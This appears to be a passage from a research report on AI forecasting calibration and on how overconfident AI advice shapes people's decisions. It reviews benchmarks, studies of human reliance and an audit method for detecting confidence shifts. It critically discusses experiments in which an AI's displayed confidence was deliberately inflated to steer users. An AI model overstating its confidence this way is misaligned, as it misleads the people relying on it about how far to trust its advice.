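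| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 41% | 80.1% | +14.8 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 52% | 81.7% | +16.0 | 0.346 |

Only Claude's published Brier score and ECE roughly match its answers. The other models' scores probably compare confidence in "no" with the frequency of "yes". Average confidence is a safer measure because it counts both 20% and 80% as 80% confidence, so it doesn't matter which answer the percentage refers to. By that measure the models are still overconfident, but by 5 to 16 percentage points, much less than GPT-5.2's published ECE of 0.395 suggests. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but that conclusion relies on the same ECE, and the benchmark has no version of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning for comparison.

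Li and colleagues used ten times as many questions, sampling 3,000 from more than 600,000 settled markets on the exchange Polymarket. They also gave their six models only the question. On events settled after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, not significantly better than the constant forecast, and Qwen2.5-7B was significantly worse at 0.234.

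Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones on the same questions. Sonnet 4.6 did not differ significantly from Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's. Going by the published scores for each subject, about 60% of that decline came from geopolitics, politics and finance, which made up only 112 of about 1,500 questions. On the 34 geopolitical questions, the Brier score rose from 0.102 to 0.229. With so few questions, one or two surprising events could have had a large effect.

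Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, so 480 of the questions treated as unseen were settled before its cutoff. It still did no better than Sonnet 4.5, so either it had memorized little about those events or memorization hid a decline in its forecasting. Other results do suggest memorization. On events up to the end of 2024, every Claude model did better on the most heavily traded third of markets than on the least traded third, and on later events this reversed. One would expect this pattern if the training text had covered the prominent earlier events well.

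### Calibration and discrimination on real events

Murphy's decomposition splits a Brier score into components, one of which measures calibration. Li and colleagues give the components for Claude Opus, and Nel's counts are detailed enough to calculate them for Opus 4.5. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports them for several models on 1,499 questions that AI agents wrote from news articles and company forecasts.

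| Model and questions | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Kalshi | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Opus, Polymarket, to end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Opus, Polymarket, after June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5 Mini, generated questions | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.207 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5, generated questions | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.149 |

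Opus discriminated equally well on the Kalshi questions and the later Polymarket questions, with a resolution of 0.034 on both, but its calibration was worse on Kalshi, with a reliability term of 0.020 against 0.012. The 95% interval for the 0.012 runs from 0.007 to 0.021, so the difference in calibration may be noise. The Kalshi outcomes were closer to an even split, which raised the uncertainty term. This accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two Brier scores, so most of the gap reflects a difference in the questions rather than in skill.

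The two Polymarket rows can mislead in a similar way. Opus had a better Brier score on the later events, even though it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones (its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034). The score improved because Opus was better calibrated and the outcomes were more lopsided.

A test on cancer trials gives a much clearer case of calibration changing alone. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) scored forecasts of whether late-stage trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 of a base-rate forecast. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which adjusts each probability $p$ to $p'$ with two fitted constants:

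$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

When $a$ is positive, the correction preserves the order of the forecasts, as temperature scaling does (where $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$). DeepSeek's Brier score fell to 0.148, going from worse than the base rate to clearly better, although its ranking of the trials did not change.

DeepSeek also contradicted its own confident forecasts when asked again. Over six runs, its forecast jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of a 150-trial subset, whereas a typical forecast from any of the models moved by only about two points. A user who asked only once would not have seen these reversals. On average, the models in this test were also too pessimistic. Their mean forecasts of completion ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials finished.

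Bosse and colleagues found that stronger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, with overall Brier scores ranging from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was an exception. It scored better overall than GPT-5 Mini only because its discrimination was better, and its calibration was slightly worse. These differences are small, and some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. A human check of 100 questions found two that were resolved incorrectly and two more that should have been voided. Such errors make a well-calibrated forecaster who often says 99% look overconfident.

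Newer models tend to forecast better on both counts when they have evidence to read, but an upgrade doesn't guarantee better calibration. The newer Claude models that showed no improvement on Polymarket were given only the question. A newer model's advantage may lie mostly in how it finds and weighs evidence, which a test that provides only the question can't measure.

### AI and expert forecasters in late 2026

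The best specialised AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Some of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute project that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench uses two kinds of question, "market" questions from forecasting platforms and "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

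In October 2025, superforecasters still clearly outperformed language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

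AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions. Specialised systems like Cassi's add a great deal to a language model. Cassi's breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

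A statistically indistinguishable result does not establish equal accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind, so the last three may have been somewhat worse than the superforecasters, with too few questions to show it. Lightning Rod, which has its own model on the leaderboard, reports index scores from the same month of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for that model. The index is $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, so these correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

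The human forecasts are also old, since the institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024. The newest models answered none of the questions in its initial superforecaster sample. The institute compares the two by adjusting for question difficulty, which assumes that the adjustment holds across two years of different questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far lean towards short-term questions and dataset questions, where AI has advantages. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute agrees that language models may have an edge on dataset questions.

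The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which its professional forecasters and the best bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, gives the averages. In the second quarter of 2025 the ten best bots scored −20.03, which means that they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. The figure was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, a shortfall of about 0.3%.

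The summer difference has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals may still be ahead or slightly behind. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The result applies only to the best bots, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI has also done well in open competition, winning the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). One win among many entrants may be partly luck, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents also held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

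Most users, though, consult a general-purpose chatbot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that these models are about six months behind the specialised systems. It is also unclear how well either kind answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. These questions are often closer to what a client needs to know than a plain forecast is.

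### Training on resolved events

Settled questions can also serve as training data. The model forecasts an event, and once the outcome is known, its reward is the negative Brier score. Xu, Tang and colleagues describe a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. They caution that the result suggests, but does not establish, that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

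Real outcomes provide a noisy training signal. If an event has a true probability of 70% and the reward is the negative Brier score, a perfect forecast earns −0.09 when the event happens and −0.49 when it doesn't, while the average benefit of saying 70% instead of 60% is only 0.01. It is also hard to tell from a single outcome which search or reasoning step helped. Under some training set-ups, the model may settle on always predicting the base rate, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

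One response is to train on more events. One group generated tens of thousands of questions from news stories and rewarded the model for both accuracy and the Brier score. Another response is to reward the model for matching market prices, which arrive continuously and vary less than a yes-or-no outcome. But prices reflect traders' mistakes, and a model trained on prices will learn those mistakes too.

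*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) most clearly separates gains in calibration from gains in discrimination, though it concerns scientific hypotheses rather than news events. Off-the-shelf models were systematically underconfident when given evidence about a hypothesis. Training with proper scoring rules substantially improved both calibration and discrimination, but only the calibration gain carried over to unfamiliar fields. Platt scaling, a simple correction that takes far less compute, came close to the trained models' calibration, so the main added benefit of training was better discrimination in the fields it covered.

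Published results often combine gains in calibration with gains in discrimination. The forecasting company Mantic used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8. The score rises with better calibration or better discrimination, so the improvement could have come from either. The evaluation was also a backtest, where leakage is harder to rule out than in a live tournament.

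### Market prices and unidentified causes

A system can forecast well by repeating the market's price for an event, which gives it the market's Brier score without any judgement of its own. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* tested four agents that could search the web. The share of forecasts that cited the betting market ranged from 12% to 100% across agents, and none of the four had a better Brier score than the market. The agents named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but their returns on virtual bets ranged from −18% to +10%. With only 104 matches, much of that spread may be luck.

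*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that frontier models' contribution beyond the price stayed near zero across 25 rounds of ForecastBench and did not grow with scale. Superforecasters contributed at least ten times as much, but that figure comes from a single round. The analysis appeared in June 2026, before the institute reported parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection, that an AI anchored to market trackers will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when traders are overreacting to news. Its evidence is one question about the Federal Reserve, on which superforecasters held steady and were right.

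For most decisions, an AI advisor has no market prices to follow. A system that forecasts elections and interest rates well by following such prices may be much less accurate, and no less confident, about whether a particular family business will survive the year.

Even a clean, live record seldom shows why one forecaster is better calibrated than another. Two models on a leaderboard usually differ in training data, size and post-training, and often in search tools. Some tournament teams also recalibrate their probabilities or cap extreme ones before submitting them, so a well-calibrated entry may come from an overconfident model. Each season also brings new questions with new base rates, so a change in a system's score between seasons may be due entirely to the questions.

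Bosse and colleagues' procedure removes some of these differences. Their agents gathered and stored evidence for each question in October 2025, before most outcomes were known. Any model could later forecast from the same material, and Gemini 3 Pro, released after that research was finished, used what GPT-5 had found. Researchers could give the same stored evidence to a model before and after a single step of post-training, provided that both versions' training data ended before the events. The difference in their forecasts would then come from that step.

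## What overconfident advice does to the people who use it

Suppose a client bets repeatedly, at even odds, on an advisor's predictions. Staking a fraction $f$ of the available funds multiplies them by $1+f$ after a win and by $1-f$ after a loss. If each prediction has a probability $p$ of being right, the funds typically grow each round by a factor of

$$(1+f)^{p}(1-f)^{1-p}$$

Growth is fastest at $f = 2p-1$, which investors call the Kelly stake. With a 60% chance of winning, the client stakes 20% of the funds and gains about 2% a round. If the advisor states 90% for the same predictions, the same rule leads the client to stake 80% and lose about 25% a round. After ten rounds with six wins, 1,000 dollars has become 1,223 dollars in the first case and 54 dollars in the second, with the same hit rate. (The average across many clients would still rise with the larger stake, because a few lucky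 ones would win enormous sums while most lost nearly everything.)

If the advisor states $q$ when the true probability is $p$, the client's logarithmic growth falls short of the best possible by

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and stated probabilities, and also how much the exaggeration worsens the expected log loss. For this client, log loss, a proper scoring rule, therefore measures miscalibration directly in lost growth. When the true probability is 60%, growth falls to zero once the advisor states just under 70%, so exaggerating by ten points turns a profitable edge into a loss. Understatement costs less here, since a client told 50% bets nothing and forgoes the 2% growth.

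The harm from overconfident advice depends on whether people believe the stated confidence and let it affect what they do. A client who bet a fixed ten dollars on every prediction, for example, would lose nothing because of the exaggeration.

### How expressed confidence changes decisions

Wording alone can take people from almost never relying on an answer to almost always relying on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

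| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise. The phrase "I would answer it's" hardly claims any confidence, yet about two thirds of people relied on it. An advisor that omits its doubts may therefore get much of the trust that an openly confident one gets.

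*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of how a shift in an AI's confidence affects users. Participants identified the city in a photo as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each group had 42 people, who made 30 decisions each after ten practice tasks without feedback.

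| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI increased misuse, meaning that people adopted more advice that was wrong. The underconfident AI made people reject more advice that was right. Both errors reduced the benefit of the advice by about the same amount. Across 1,260 decisions, the calibrated AI added 150 right answers, the overconfident one 91 and the underconfident one 82.

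Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. They had little chance of noticing, because nobody told them which answers were right. Even a full record of the practice tasks would hardly have helped, since an advisor that is right 80% of the time still gets seven or fewer answers right out of ten in about a third of cases.

The three groups also reported similar levels of trust in the AI, although they acted on its advice at very different rates. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and treats it as a behavior rather than a feeling. The photo experiment supports that choice, because a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

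The task was easy to explain and carried low stakes, and the AI was a script with preset answers. But an exaggeration of ten points is not extreme, since average confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 to 16 points in Nel's test on prediction-market questions.

### Confidence that passes to the user

An advisor's confidence may also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so its advice on that question could not have affected either.

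The AI's confidence averaged 80.4%, close to its accuracy of 80%. People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the middle stage and was still closer afterwards than at the start, but their accuracy stayed at about 64%. Most people were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse. More accurate people tended to be slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer detectable in the later stages.

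The experiment did not vary the AI's confidence, so the cause is less certain than the title suggests. Li and colleagues point out that people who began above 80% moved down while those below moved up, so the AI did not make everyone more confident. However, people who begin with unusually high or low confidence often drift towards the average even without an AI's influence. A group shown an AI with 60% confidence, or no AI, would have separated the two explanations.

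The results also suggest that a confident AI could do harm indirectly, by making its users surer of themselves and so leading them to ignore it when it is right. When the AI served as an advisor, people with poorly calibrated confidence were more likely to reject right advice, somewhat less likely to accept wrong advice, and less accurate overall. These are correlations between people, so they don't establish that the AI's confidence caused the rejections.

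Random assignment gives better evidence that advice itself raises self-confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a work retreat. In their second experiment, with 300 participants, those assigned to see a chatbot's plan became more confident in the chatbot and in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each chatbot plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice what was missing. Better plans may have justified part of their extra confidence, but it did not come from careful checking.

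Longer explanations can affect users much as explicit statements of confidence do. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) studied the gap between a model's accuracy and users' estimates of it in experiments with 301 people. According to Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without improving their discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Making an assistant more talkative could therefore have this effect even if its answers and confidence numbers stayed the same.

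People also overestimate their results when AI does help them. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems from a law-school admission test. In the first, a language model raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most. With AI, this difference shrank or disappeared, so even a person's skill was little guide to how much to discount their confidence.

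### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

A user who doubts an answer can decline to act on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes that decision. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the model supplying the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

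In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also compared unpaid participants with participants who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined: without AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
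|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, and it reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as when people had to request it. Across the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. The advice therefore led people to answer wrongly not only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", but also when they would otherwise have been right.

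Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it in the unpaid groups, and 38 and 74 in the paid groups. Unpaid participants' average confidence was within two points of their accuracy without AI, but exceeded their accuracy by 66 points with AI.

In the paid groups in experiment 3, people without AI got 27% of questions right and about 32% wrong, which works out to a loss of about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about six cents per question.

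Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Participants could not see that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Under the ten-cent payments, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%. The paid participants with AI put their chance at 74% on average, so they were right to answer given what they believed. That belief was badly wrong, and nothing in the experiment corrected it.

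The experiments are strong evidence that wrong AI advice can remove people's doubts as well as change their answers. They can't show what an overconfident tone adds, because the researchers never varied the advisor's confidence. A hedged wrong answer might have left more people willing to say that they didn't know. The experiments also had no group that received reliable advice, which would also make people decline to answer less often, but with good reason. The result is therefore little help in estimating how often AI advice misleads people in everyday use.

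### Forecasts and business decisions

Overconfident advice can still improve a decision if it contains enough information that the user lacks. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people one of two assistants to help them answer forecasting questions. They instructed one assistant to follow the methods of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups forecast more accurately than a control group, which used an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

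The control group received less confident advice, but it also had a weaker model. The experiment therefore shows that the help from a more capable assistant outweighed any damage from its overconfidence, not that the overconfidence was harmless. An assistant with the same knowledge and better calibration might have helped more.

In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* study, executives forecast the price of Nvidia's shares a month ahead, then either discussed the question with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT before revising their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the discussion group.

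That comparison is between consulting ChatGPT and consulting colleagues, who may have encouraged caution, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT changes a forecast made alone. All the forecasts were also for one company's shares. In a stronger market, the same optimism might have looked like skill, as it did in rising weeks for the edited Gemma model in Fafuła's trading experiment. The evidence for the shift in optimism is therefore stronger than the evidence for the harm to accuracy. The study also didn't vary ChatGPT's confidence, so ChatGPT's tone may have mattered less than the material it gave the executives.

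### The case for overstating confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might correct the error. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. People marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their answer. They did so only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were on every task.

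Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of this behaviour, with one part predicting whether a person would respond to the advice and another predicting how far they would move. They used it to choose a new confidence to display. If $A$ is the log-odds of the advice, the displayed confidence in the recommended answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the confidence shown stays the same. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes advice with 60% confidence appear as 80%, and no advice appears below 73%. The adjustment never changes the recommended answer. The team chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the predicted log loss of people's final answers.

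The exaggerated advice then improved final accuracy in new experiments. Among British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the combined American and British data ($p = 0.009$).

The team also reports a large gain in "correct confidence", which counts confidence in a right answer as positive and in a wrong one as negative. This is weaker evidence because the measure is not a proper scoring rule. Someone with probability $p$ of being right and confidence $c$ on this scale expects a score of $c(2p-1)$, so anyone who is right more than half the time scores best by claiming complete certainty. Greater overconfidence would therefore raise their score without better judgement.

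#### When the argument holds

The benefit depends on the advisor being better than the user. If a user with accuracy $h$ adopts answers from an advisor with accuracy $a$ on a random share $s$ of questions, the combined accuracy is

$$h + s(a-h)$$

On the paintings, people were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, so raising adoption by ten percentage points would add 2.6 points of accuracy. On income, people were right 70% of the time and the advice 78%, so the same increase would add only 0.8 points. If the advisor is less accurate than the user, greater adoption lowers accuracy.

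People are selective about the advice they take. In the photo experiment by Li and colleagues, people working alone were right about 65% of the time and the advisor 70%. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, which would put them at about 77%, above the advisor. They must have been fairly good at choosing which advice to take. When the AI exaggerated its confidence, they took more of its advice but chose less well, and about 40% of the gain disappeared.

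In the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to fit their model, people's final answers were less accurate than the advice on all four tasks. A developer can use this comparison to judge whether to encourage users to follow the advice more often. If people and AI together do worse than the AI alone, greater deference would help on average, but if they do better, pushing them to defer may lose that advantage.

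The effect of exaggerated confidence also depends on the kind of decision. Exaggeration helps a person choosing between two labels when it leads them to the better one. The client in the staking example already accepts the advisor's predictions and uses the confidence only to decide how much to bet, so exaggeration can only do harm.

The experiment also gave participants no chance to learn that the displayed confidence was too high. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but received no feedback on individual questions. People who discovered the inflated confidence might discount the advice more heavily than before. The "AI" was the average of earlier participants' answers, and no experts took part. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. Their results still show that calibrating an advisor's numbers does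 not ensure that people use them well.

### Hedged wording

The opposite intervention makes the advisor sound less certain. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw AI answers based on Microsoft's Copilot, with either no hedges or hedges on half the answers. The hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could use other sources.

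| Condition | Agreed with AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People reported doing their own internet search for 93% of questions when they had no AI, compared with 19% when they had unhedged AI answers.

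The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were right. The AI was also wrong on half the questions by design. Much of the gain must therefore have come from people relying less on a poor advisor, and the same hedges could do harm with a better one.

In an exploratory breakdown, first-person hedges lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. These effects would cancel out for an AI that is right about 74% of the time, and hedging every answer from a more accurate AI would lower people's accuracy overall. For general hedges, the break-even point is about 57%. These estimates are too uncertain to serve as design rules, but they show that hedging every answer is not a safe default. Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, which requires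 a model whose confidence is reliably lower when it is wrong.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with average intention falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that judges its assistant by how much people like using it would therefore have a reason to remove these hedges, even though they made users more accurate.

### Warnings and feedback

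Li and colleagues repeated the photo experiment with 126 new participants and told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback during the ten practice tasks. The share of people who recognized that the overconfident AI was overconfident rose from 26% to 74%, and its misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%. But people also rejected more of its right answers, and the gain in accuracy barely changed, from 7.2 points to 8.0.

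People lowered their trust in the AI's accuracy as well as in its confidence, although its accuracy had not changed. Ideally, they would have subtracted about ten points from each confidence figure and otherwise treated the advice as before. A developer who knows the size of the exaggeration can subtract it in software before the user sees the number. That looks like a better remedy than a warning, at least when the error is stable enough to measure.

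Feedback on each decision is more effective when an advisor is consistently bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model to defend the right answer in all of the first four discussions, the wrong answer in all four, or each answer in two. They used the fifth discussion to measure how much people had come to rely on the model.

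With feedback after each discussion, people relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone which model was wrong, even though they could question it and had some basis for judging its arguments.

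One or two corrections are enough to raise suspicion about a model that is wrong every time. The advisor in the staking example is harder to catch because it is often right. If it states 90% confidence and gets only six out of ten forecasts right, that is strong evidence of exaggeration, since a true 90% forecaster would do that badly only about 1% of the time. But by then the client has lost about 95% of the money. When forecasts take months to resolve, collecting even ten outcomes may take a long time.

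Feedback also limited how much the AI's confidence spread to people in the income experiment by Li and colleagues. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, their confidence in the final stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. People learn about their own accuracy as well as the AI's from this feedback, which they don't from a warning about the AI.

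### Payment for accuracy and second opinions

Paying people for accuracy helped a little in the film experiments. In experiment 3, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the payments before every question, and the share who declined to answer with AI available rose from 2% to 8%. Participants with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% of paid participants without AI. The payments were small, so larger ones might have a larger effect, but payment can only make people more careful and doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

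Consulting several AI systems can supply some of that information. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs as they predicted income, reoffending and the outcome of speed dates. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisors than with one, but five brought no further gain. A majority vote of three such advisors would be right 78% of the time if they erred independently.

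Agreement among the AIs also encouraged overreliance, while a single AI that disagreed reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people. The advisors in this experiment were simple statistical models that the researchers had selected for their varied predictions. Commercial chatbots may share more of their errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. A user who gets the same confident answer from three of them may therefore learn little more than from asking one, but feel considerably surer of the answer.

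## How to detect a confidence shift

Users rarely notice when an advisor overstates its confidence, so the organisation that deploys it has to check, ideally before replacing one version with another. The basic method is a paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same questions from the same evidence. Much of the procedure follows Fafuła's stock-market experiment in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*.

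### An audit before the switch

A deploying organisation could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the main measure, the smallest change that would matter and the method of analysis before running either version.
2. Store a set of questions with all the evidence the advisor will see, including search results. Some should concern events that happen after both versions' training data end.
3. Run the old version twice and the new version once, with identical text and settings and several answers per question.
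4. Record the stated number, the wording, the choice and the agreement among repeated answers separately.
5. Offer both versions lotteries with stated odds.
6. Calculate the difference on each question, and resample by independent unit to get an interval.
7. Score both versions for calibration and discrimination as the outcomes arrive.

The second run of the old version measures noise. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable token, rounding errors can change its answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was rerun with nothing changed, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, the figure was 2.4% to 2.8%.

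Each channel needs a separate record because the channels can shift in different directions. Fafuła's edited Gemma stated slightly lower confidence but used fewer words of uncertainty, and a combined score could have hidden both changes. Testing more channels also raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time, which is why step 1 sets a single main measure. A short pilot on other questions helps in choosing that measure. Fafuła could also have learned from a pilot that one registered prediction concerned confidence levels the models almost never stated.

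Wording is the hardest channel to score because a count of uncertain words depends on the word list. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing whole sets of responses. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the size of the difference between the two sets and a p-value. It assumes that distances between embeddings match human judgements of similarity, and it can show that the text has changed but not that it sounds more confident.

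For risk appetite, the lottery that Mikaelson and colleagues used works well, provided each version is given the options in both orders. The test should also include pairs in which one lottery pays less in every outcome. A version that often picks the worse lottery is probably misreading the odds, so its certainty equivalent means little. If the two versions differ on 20% of the choices, about 160 independent choices are enough to detect a ten-point change in the share of risky choices.

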